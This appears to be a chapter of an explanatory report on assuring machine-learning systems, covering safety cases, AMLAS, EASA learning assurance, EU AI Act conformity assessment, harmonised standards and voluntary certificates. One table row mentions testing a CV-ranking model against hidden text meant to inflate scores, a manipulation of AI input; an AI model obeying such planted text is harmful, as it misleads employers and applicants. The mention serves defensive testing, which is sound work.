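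A company that uses a general-purpose model for one task can still define a domain. For example, an insurer whose model sorts incoming letters could draw 299 letters at random from those that arrived after it finished setting up the system, and have experts check how the model sorted them. If the experts find no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate for letters of this kind is below 1%, as long as it keeps the same model version and instructions.

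## What is an assurance case, and how has European research used it?

An assurance case is a written argument that has to cover both test results and the questions they leave open. For example, a test with 299 random cases and no errors is good evidence that a system's error rate is below 1%, but it doesn't show whether 1% is low enough or what happens when conditions change. Hauer and colleagues applied this kind of argument to fairness. If the argument is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

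Manufacturers need such arguments most where no standard specifies which tests to run. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that the European Machinery Directive and its harmonised standards cover some software that controls safety-relevant behaviour, but not machine learning. This makes it difficult to introduce suitable safety concepts for autonomous mobile robots. Adler and Klaes, who worked on the German project ExamAI, therefore proposed assurance cases as a basis for audits. The robot maker explains why it considers the robot safe, and an auditor looks for gaps in the argument.

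### The parts of a case

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence, an argument for why the evidence supports the claims, and the context in which they hold. Suppose a hospital wants to run a driverless shuttle on its campus, with a camera and a machine learning model that detects pedestrians. A very small case could look like this:

- Main claim: on at least 99% of approaches to an occupied crossing, the shuttle detects the pedestrian early enough to stop.
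- Context: the five crossings on the campus, in daylight, at no more than 30 km/h.
- Argument: the shuttle can stop in time if it detects the pedestrian from 25 metres away and can brake within that distance. Two smaller claims are therefore enough.
- First smaller claim: the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians at 25 metres. Evidence: 299 test approaches without a miss.
- Second smaller claim: the shuttle can stop within 25 metres. Evidence: 40 brake tests, in which the longest stop, with a full load on a wet road, took 17 metres.
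- Assumption: the test approaches resemble those in daily use.

An auditor can challenge each part separately and find gaps that the test results don't show. Daylight is part of the stated context, for example, but nothing in the case prevents the shuttle from running after dark. The team would have to add a claim that the shuttle hands control to a member of staff when the light fades, and find evidence for it. The auditor might also learn that the tests took place in August, when the campus nursery was closed. The assumption then fails, because the detector was never tested on small children.

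Real cases can contain hundreds of claims, so engineers often draw them as diagrams. In the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles contain claims, parallelograms contain the strategy for splitting a claim into smaller ones, and circles contain evidence. Other shapes mark context, assumptions and justifications. A diamond under a claim or strategy means the team still has to develop it, which gives an auditor a good place to start.

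### Six stages for a machine learning component

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, sets out a six-stage method for building a safety case alongside the component. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made GSN diagram, and together these diagrams form the argument.

| AMLAS stage | What the team must produce, besides its part of the argument |
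|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, in terms of what the whole system has to do |
| Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and the results of checking that they are the right ones |
| Data | Data requirements with reasons, three datasets, a log of how the team made them, and the results of checking them |
| Learning | The model, a log of development decisions, and internal test results |
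| Verification | Independent results for every requirement, and a log of how the team obtained them |
| Deployment | A log of the errors to expect in use, and test results for the complete system |

In the scoping stage, the team identifies which dangers the component could contribute to. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a car whose detector must identify and correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. How strict such a requirement must be depends on the rest of the vehicle. If the detector and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their failures are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. Heavy rain may affect both, so the team would have to justify assuming independence.

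In the second stage, the team translates the requirement into numbers, because a phrase such as "correct position" is too vague to test a model that works with pixels. The box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. The position may be off by at most five pixels, and the model must detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must also work for any pose and across a defined range of lighting. Experts review these numbers, or the team simulates a car that meets them and checks whether it drives safely.

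This translation is easy to get wrong. If nearly all the test images show an empty crossing, a detector that never reports anyone can pass an accuracy test, like the credit model that predicts everyone will repay. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. They also note that some errors are worse than others, since a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than one that reads it as 30 mph.

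For the data stage, AMLAS requires criteria for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Completeness is hard to achieve. A model that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction has to handle 16,856 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% for each combination, a team would need about five million images. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most datasets will have gaps, but they require the team to identify the gaps and explain why they don't matter for safety. How images are labelled can also greatly affect the error rate. In a study they cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

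The developers build the model with one dataset and test it with a second. Other people collect a third, the verification dataset, by looking for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they keep it secret from the developers. Because the collectors concentrate on difficult situations, a good safety case also needs a random sample to measure the error rate in ordinary traffic.

In the verification stage, the team checks every requirement at least once, through testing or mathematical proof. A proof can be certain but not very useful. For example, Hawkins and colleagues mention proofs that a model's answer for one image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.06. An engineer can learn little from such a proof about whether the model works in the rain.

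The last stage concerns the complete system, which has to remain safe when the model makes mistakes. In one AMLAS example, a car decides by majority vote over several consecutive images. If the detector finds a pedestrian in 80% of images and its misses are independent, a majority vote over five images finds 94%. But someone standing behind a parked van is hidden in all five, so the real benefit will be smaller. The car must also monitor the assumptions behind the case. If the team assumed daylight, the car can measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

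AMLAS covers only the machine learning component. It takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, including how much risk is acceptable, and records this as an assumption. If those requirements are wrong, a car could be dangerous even with a flawless AMLAS case. The method also focuses on models trained on labelled examples before use.

### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects much of the same evidence for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic management, and calls this learning assurance. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA defines this as the planned and systematic work of showing, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements, work on new data and withstand disturbances.

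Aviation engineers traditionally picture development as a V. They work down from the requirements to the code, then up through tests that compare the result with the requirements. EASA's process looks like a W because it goes down and up twice. On the first descent, the developers specify and prepare the data and train the model, and on the way up they verify the trained model. Then they convert it into software for the aircraft's smaller computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour, for example if that computer stores the model's weights with fewer decimal places.

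Before collecting data, the applicant defines an operational design domain for the component, much like the application domain in the previous section. This domain can be narrower than the conditions in which the aircraft flies. For example, an aircraft may have to land in fog even though its camera system for finding the runway is only meant for clear weather. EASA wants the component to detect inputs from outside its domain so that the crew or another system can take over.

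EASA and AMLAS differ mainly in how they organise the evidence. EASA lists objectives, and the applicant has to say how it will meet each one. A list is easier for an inspector to check, but it doesn't include an argument for why the objectives together are enough. An AMLAS case has to include that argument, which takes more judgement to assess.

EASA also limits where developers may use machine learning. Aviation engineers give software a level from A to E, where A means a failure could be catastrophic. For now, EASA will accept models trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and models trained without labels only at level D. Developers normally have some scope to assign a lower level to one part of a system if other parts provide protection, but EASA rules this out within machine learning components. AMLAS is more flexible here because a backup can justify a weaker requirement.

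EASA might accept some overlap between the training and test data for less critical applications, which is questionable. Overlap can make a mediocre model look excellent, as the chest X-ray example in an earlier section showed. A failure may do less harm in these applications, but overlap makes the test result just as unreliable.

These documents were still guidance and proposals in September 2026. EASA published its first proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (EASA, 2026). They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period ended in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond to the comments in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released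 a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that may operate with no human present (EASA, 2026).

### Trying the methods on cars, trains and spacecraft

Hawkins and colleagues had not yet validated AMLAS on case studies when they published it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), from Sweden, tested the process on SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. SMIRK's developers wrote a complete AMLAS case for its detector, with all 34 of the documents and other items that the method requires. They released the software and the case under an open-source licence, so anyone can look for gaps in the argument.

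The SMIRK case shows that a team can carry out AMLAS from beginning to end. The case is weak evidence that the detector would be safe on a road, because SMIRK runs only in a simulator and the team chose a very simple operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often represent sensor noise poorly, such as stray reflections in a laser scanner.

Carmakers would also have to agree on what a convincing case looks like. This was the aim of KI-Absicherung ("AI assurance"), a German project led by Volkswagen. Fraunhofer IAIS, which also produced the assessment catalogue, was the scientific coordinator. The project summary *KI Absicherung* lists 24 partners and a budget of €41 million, including €19.2 million in public funding. According to fortiss' *KI Absicherung*, the partners used pedestrian detection to develop an example of a full argument and the process for producing it.

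The project ended in 2022. According to the science news service idw, its main result was an industry consensus on how to build an evidence-based safety argument systematically. The partners also developed test methods and integrated them into this approach. Consensus on what a case should contain helps an auditor notice what is missing. But it doesn't show that a given detector is safe, and companies that all sell cars could agree on a standard that is too lenient. At the end of the project, the partners announced plans to take their results to ASAM, an automotive standards organisation, and to the committee for ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with AI safety in road vehicles. The announcement doesn't show whether either body adopted the results.

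SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center from 2022 to 2025, addressed a later part of the argument, how a system detects that its model may be wrong. *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, the project's report in the EU's CORDIS research database, describes three checks that run alongside the model. The first looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as a dog in front of a system trained to recognise people. The second estimates whether the model's prediction for a familiar-looking input is trustworthy. The third detects inputs that contain too little information, for example because two objects overlap.

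These checks could provide evidence for the deployment stage of an AMLAS case, where the team has to show that the system will notice dangerous errors. But each check can fail. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians and a check catches 90% of these misses, the system still overlooks one pedestrian in 500. The check will also raise false alarms, and a car that brakes unnecessarily can cause an accident.

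By March 2024, the SAFEXPLAIN partners had defined a development process for safety-relevant models and moved their car, railway and space applications to their chosen computer, an NVIDIA Orin. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a smaller demonstration that they presented in July 2025. The demonstration's software monitors a system for drift and sensor faults. It is intended for assisted braking in cars and for detecting anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics in trains. AIKO, the partner responsible for the space application, reports that the project produced guidelines, software libraries and tools and validated them in all three case studies.

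These are the partners' own accounts. According to CORDIS, the plan included a review by outside certification experts and by Exida, itself a partner. The interim report says that relevant organisations had assessed the development process positively, which is encouraging, but this assessment did not cover the finished applications. The partners also discussed their work with standards bodies and gave them practical examples. Like KI-Absicherung, SAFEXPLAIN has clearer results in methods and tools than in adopted standards.

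Developers of general-purpose models have become interested in the same idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that their safety frameworks usually set out how the company manages risk, whereas a safety case assesses one system. In September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for such cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company describes them as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

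### Recording doubts

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they have a reason to find their own argument convincing. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod aircraft of the British Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open, and the case failed to identify the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

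The shuttle's developers could make the same mistake. Suppose it has driven 100,000 kilometres without hitting anyone, and the team concludes that it must be safe. This record rules out only an accident rate above roughly one in 33,000 kilometres, by the rule of thumb from the previous section. A team that is already convinced will probably not do that calculation, and leaving it out will not make the GSN diagram look any less tidy.

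Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that testing alone is sufficient for high-risk systems, and have responded with an approach called Assurance 2.0. It requires the team to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or a step in the argument might not follow. The team records each defeater in the case, next to the claim it threatens. It must then refute the defeater with evidence, change the system or the argument, or accept the remaining doubt and justify why the risk is tolerable. Refuted defeaters stay in the case, so a reviewer can see which problems the team considered and judge the answers.

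Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a piece of evidence measures from what the team infers from it. In the shuttle case, the measurement is 299 approaches without a miss, and the inference is that the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians. A possible defeater is that the same 12 volunteers played the pedestrians in every test. As with repeated photos of the same painted part, the 299 approaches might then provide no more evidence than 12 would, and the true miss rate could be 20%. The team can't resolve this doubt by argument and would have to repeat the test with ordinary passers-by.

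According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the search can end when the team is confident that no credible new information would change the decision. This standard is demanding, but the team still decides what is credible, so developers who believe in their shuttle can fill the case with weak doubts and refute them all. An outside auditor can guard against this by listing defeaters before reading the team's own. If the auditor lists the nursery, the volunteers and the missing light sensor, and the team has recorded none of them, the rest of the case deserves much less trust.

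## What does European law require before a high-risk system is sold?

The EU's AI Act requires the providers of some systems to gather much of the same evidence as an assurance case before they sell those systems, although it doesn't require the assurance case itself. A provider is a company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The bank from the earlier sections is therefore the provider of its credit model, although it never sells the model. Under the Act, organisations that use a system in their work are deployers.

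The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of national arrangements for conformity assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

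A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

### Which systems are high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, for example on lifts, toys and medical devices. The system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party assessment. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only assists users, improves performance or checks quality no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The scratch detector from an earlier section still falls outside this definition.

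Other systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider may decide that a system in one of these areas isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption could apply to software that converts CVs into a common layout. It never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of people's personal characteristics, so software that scores applicants remains high-risk.

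The provider itself decides whether an exemption applies, documents the decision and registers the system in an EU database. Before the amendment, the entry had to include a short summary of the provider's reasons. Now it only has to name the exemption, so an outsider who doubts the classification has less information for checking it. National authorities can still request the full assessment. If the provider wrongly applies an exemption, none of the later checks apply, as with a wrong "low" rating in the Fraunhofer catalogue.

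### What the provider has to show

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants by their CVs has to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act, because Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

| Requirement | What the Act asks for | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse | Check whether the ranking pushes down people who took parental leave |
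| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | Compare the applicants in the training data with those who apply now |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Keep a file from which authorities can judge compliance | Describe the model, the data, the tests and the reasons for design choices |
| Logging (Article 12) | Have the system record events automatically | Store the model version and ranking for each vacancy |
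| Transparency (Article 13) | Give deployers instructions that let them interpret the output | State the accuracy for different groups and name the jobs nobody tested |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people understand the system's limits and override it | Let recruiters open every CV and change the order |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level and keep it | Test CVs with hidden text meant to raise the score |

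None of these articles sets a pass mark, but Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and thresholds it has defined beforehand. Suppose the company decides that the share of well-qualified applicants whom the software places in the top quarter may differ by at most five percentage points between men and women. The test gives 61% for men and 52% for women, so the software fails. With a limit of ten points, it would have passed. The threshold has to suit the system's purpose, so an authority could object to ten points, but probably only after employers had begun using the software.

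Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, which privacy law can make difficult to use. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment moved this exception into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other systems. An organisation may use the exception only if other data, including synthetic data, would be insufficient and no other party has access to the sensitive data. It must delete that data once it has corrected the bias.

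These conditions protect applicants but make auditing harder. An outside auditor who arrives a year later may be unable to repeat the fairness test because the company has deleted the data on ethnic origin. The company would need to keep the test code, the total number of applicants in each group and the results. Even then, the auditor would have to trust that staff counted correctly.

Article 17 also requires the company to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for how it designs, tests, documents and monitors its products. These must cover, among other things, data management, the reporting of serious incidents and the responsibilities of managers and staff. The amendment lets small and medium-sized companies meet parts of this requirement in a simplified way.

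### The recruitment tool: internal control

For the recruitment tool, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself, using the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the Act. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the software meets the requirements. Then it checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after the sale match the documentation.

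If the company is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the software's compliance. It then affixes a digital CE marking and registers itself and the software in the EU database. It must keep the declaration and the documentation for ten years. The CE marking on this software therefore records the provider's own statement, not an official approval.

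Annex VI allows the people who built the software to check it. Internal control is a first-party activity in the first section's terms, and may be less independent than an ordinary internal audit.

Most other uses in Annex III follow the same route, including credit scoring, exam marking and decisions on public benefits.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
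| Biometric systems | A notified body, unless the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Whoever assesses the machine under the Machinery Regulation | New AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

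### The stadium camera: a notified body

Another company makes software that compares the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification, because it identifies people at a distance without their active involvement. Whether a stadium may use it also depends on data protection law. The Act prohibits the police from using live identification in public places, with narrow exceptions.

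The provider of such a system can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications issued by the Commission, for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. If these don't exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, it needs a notified body.

Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system, then examines the software's technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, demand more evidence and run its own tests if the provider's tests don't convince it. If the software passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years and periodically audits the quality management system. If the notified body refuses the certificate because of the training data, the provider has to retrain the model before applying again.

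Human oversight is stricter for this system than for the recruitment tool. Before a stadium turns anyone away because the software identified them as banned, at least two competent people must separately verify the identification. This check matters because most alarms can be false. Suppose 40,000 people attend a game, 20 of them banned. The software recognises 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, which makes about 40 false alarms. Only 31% of the 58 alarms are correct.

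If each reviewer mistakenly confirms one false alarm in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the stadium will turn away at least one innocent person at about one game in three. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake. In the worst case, they always err together, and the stadium would turn away an average of four innocent people per game. A notified body should therefore ask for a trial with real reviewers, because the software's error rate doesn't measure how well the oversight works.

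The Act also requires the logs to record the start and end of each use, the database that the software searched, the images that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified it.

If the company sold the software to the police instead, the public authority that supervises such systems would act as the notified body, and the company couldn't choose a commercial one. The assessor would then have no commercial interest in keeping a client, but one public authority would be judging a tool for another.

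### What the amendment changed for products and their assessors

The manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI follows the procedure for medical devices rather than a separate AI Act procedure, and the assessor adds the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. A model that predicts sepsis would probably take this route if sold in Europe. The European Parliament and Council have now stated expressly that the assessor must also examine the quality management system required by the AI Act. They describe this as a technical correction, but in practice it gives the assessor more to do, including follow-up audits.

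Some product laws let manufacturers do without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. The amendment also lets manufacturers of products with high-risk AI components keep this option, but only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements as well. A high-risk AI component doesn't by itself require them to use a notified body. If a system falls under both a product law in Section A of Annex I and a use in Annex III, the product law's procedure applies.

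This arrangement no longer covers machinery. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Makers of autonomous mobile robots will therefore mainly follow the machinery rules. They had no suitable standard for machine learning when Adler and Klaes proposed assurance cases for these robots.

National authorities designate notified bodies to carry out the assessments. These bodies must be independent of the provider, have staff who understand AI, and not sell consultancy that conflicts with their role. A body that already certifies medical devices may assess the AI in them if an authority has checked its independence and its competence in AI. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, which leaves the authorities about six months to decide before the duties for products begin.

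To speed this up, bodies can submit a single application for both laws where the product law provides for one. A new list of codes defines what each body may assess. To certify the stadium software, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for machine learning on images and video. The codes help prevent bodies from assessing technology they don't understand, since a laboratory that knows lifts well may know little about neural networks. The Commission must publish the designated bodies and the activities they cover, so a provider can check both before it applies.

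The Commission's AI Office becomes responsible for assessing some systems before sale, including high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and that need a third-party assessment. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, and the provider pays. This is close to having the government select the auditor, a safeguard mentioned in the first section, but it will affect few systems as long as biometrics is the main use that requires a third-party assessment.

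### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

Article 15 requires accuracy to be "appropriate" without specifying what to measure. Since 1985, EU product laws have usually contained only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard for that law. A provider who follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

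Following the standard is voluntary. The recruitment company could instead explain in its own way how it complies, but it would then have to justify every choice.

Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies, writes the standards for the AI Act. The first it produced was EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard applies in every sector and belongs to a wider set. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its reference through Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

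The recruitment company can use EN 18286 for the part of internal control that concerns its own organisation. The standard turns the duties in Article 17 into verifiable processes. Complying with it doesn't show that the ranking treats men and women alike, because a company can have exemplary testing procedures and still choose a lenient threshold.

The Act's wording is a little awkward on whether the presumption of conformity covers quality management, which is in Article 17. Article 40 grants the presumption for the requirements on the system itself, and a recital in the European Commission's request for standards likewise refers to Articles 9 to 15. The 2026 amendment, however, mentions a presumption for Article 17 too, and the Commission clearly treats that article as something a standard can cover. It examined ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, and judged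 it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's.

### Requirements without a cited standard

EN 18286 does not fully cover any of the requirements in the table for the recruitment tool. The committee is working on those requirements in separate documents, and drafts have the prefix prEN.

| Requirement | Draft |
|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 |
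| Quality of datasets, and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, part 1 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229, part 2 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |

A draft standard has no legal effect. It must go through public comment and be approved by the standards bodies, and the Commission must then review it, before its reference can appear in the Official Journal. Products that meet the corresponding requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

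In February 2025, about a dozen European Commission officials read all the draft standards in a trial of the Commission's review process. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission reports problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. Under the checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. These are good criteria for an auditor too. The checklist also includes a rule that requirements should concern the product and not the company's competence or resources, which is hard to reconcile with a standard on quality management.

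Because the standards are missing, the stadium company can't choose internal control and has to find a notified body. The recruitment company may assess itself with or without standards. If the drafts aren't ready by December 2027, it will apply the Act's general wording as it sees fit. The Commission could issue its own common specifications in place of the standards, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage and might publish guidance instead.

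When the standards arrive, the stadium company will also be able to assess itself, so there could be fewer outside checks on face recognition. That may be defensible if the standards contain demanding tests with clear limits, but if they mainly require documents, the public will have lost the independent examination and gained little in return.

### Is self-assessment enough?

The Act's recitals give practical reasons for internal control. Professional certifiers have experience with product safety, but much less with the risks that arise when software affects someone's job or loan, so lawmakers limited outside assessment for an initial period. An inexperienced certifier could charge a small company a lot and still miss a fault. The Commission can later extend the notified-body route to other uses, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether enough assessors are available.

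Supporters of self-assessment can also point out that the provider signs a declaration, has to show its file to the authorities on request, and risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. These rules may deter a company from claiming conformity without doing the work.

Critics object that providers assess their own systems, and earlier sections partly support this objection. Autischer and colleagues passed their own emotion model, and readers could question that verdict only because the team had published its results. A company under internal control doesn't have to publish its test report. A self-assessment can also be wrong without anyone being dishonest, as the case of Epic's first sepsis model showed.

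An outside assessment has weaknesses too. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, except in cases reserved for public authorities, and an assessor who follows a vague standard can reach an unclear verdict. For the recruitment tool, it probably matters more whether market surveillance authorities inspect a reasonable number of files and repeat some of the tests. The risk of a fine won't matter much if they check very few, but regularly checking files at random makes self-assessment more credible at a fraction of the cost of examining every product.

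### Who writes the standards?

The dispute over standards is about power as well as expertise, because whoever writes the standard on bias may influence which measure of fairness companies use. Engineering knowledge alone can't settle that choice, just as it couldn't in the benefits office's case. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product safety law could be a new challenge for standards writers, but replied that more civil society organisations were taking part than for other product safety laws.

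In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the committee. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working papers to the public. It based its legal argument on the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The group argued that the public should therefore know which private experts write them.

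The European Commission answered that standardisation is a "private, independently operating activity" and that the Commission may not interfere in technical content. Seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers. The Commission considers a strong industry role reasonable because the work is highly technical and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts.

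That figure offers limited reassurance, because the experts counted as "independent" could include consultants whose clients the complainants want identified. Outsiders can't check it, since the Commission holds no official statistics on affiliations and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A headcount also doesn't measure influence, since a large company can pay people to attend every meeting.

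Other interests can also take part in the process. The EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds, and smaller sums to environmental groups and trade unions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for quality management. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that could comment on the draft, including the European network of equality bodies. ANEC, which had helped to write the standard, welcomed the finished version as a stronger safeguard for consumers in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

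Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But she stressed that procedures for writing such important rules should be transparent, and made several suggestions. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced her request two days later.

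Her decision leaves the Commission to encourage more openness with the means it already has. In May, Anjinho had still wanted to find out whether the Commission had any legal instrument to require that openness. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for finished standards whose references it has published, which since October include EN 18286, but not for drafts, minutes or lists of affiliations. A job applicant could therefore ask to read the standard, but not find out which companies' experts had argued over its wording.

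## What does a voluntary certificate attest, and who checks the certifier?

The company that sells the CV-ranking software may assess its own product under the AI Act, but an employer might want an outsider's view before buying it. If the employer asks whether the software is certified, the company could truthfully answer with any of three documents that buyers often confuse: a certificate for its management system, a certificate for the software itself, or an auditor's report on its controls.

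### Three documents an employer might receive

A management-system certificate covers the organisation, and for AI it is usually based on ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. The standard requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it gives reasons. The certifier reviews the documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

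Like compliance with EN 18286, this certificate doesn't show that the software treats men and women alike, because the auditor doesn't have to test the ranking. The product may not even be finished. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that a new organisation may be able to get certified before it is fully operational, if it can show that its policies, procedures and governance are in place. That is reasonable for a management standard, but an employer who sees the logo next to a product will probably assume the certificate shows more than that.

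A product certificate concerns one system in one use. TÜV AUSTRIA's certificates are product certificates and require a statistical test on a defined application domain. The German testing company TÜV SÜD has a mark for systems that count as low-risk under the AI Act. According to Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI*, its tests vary with the application and consider factors such as robustness, data handling, functional safety and energy efficiency. One such application is a group of factory robots that coordinate their routes. A product certificate comes closest to telling the employer what it wants to know, provided the tested use matches the employer's. If the certifier tested the CV software on applications for office jobs, a hospital hiring nurses learns little from the result.

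The auditor's report usually follows ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. In the common form, called attestation, the company describes its system and controls and states that they meet certain criteria. The auditor tests that statement and gives an opinion on it. With reasonable assurance, the auditor concludes that the statement is correct in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the statement is wrong.

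Such a report can describe the tests and the exceptions the auditor found, so a reader may learn more from it than from a one-page certificate. Some reports cover only the design of the controls on a single date, while others cover whether the controls worked over several months, so the reader should also check the period. Even over several months, the auditor has usually checked only a sample. If a company updated its model 300 times in a year and the auditor found a signed approval for each of 25 updates picked at random, then at 95% confidence, up to about one update in ten could have gone out without approval.

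| Document | What it concerns | What the employer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages its work on AI | Whether the software ranks applicants accurately and fairly |
| Product certificate | One version of the software in one use | How it performs for other jobs or after an update |
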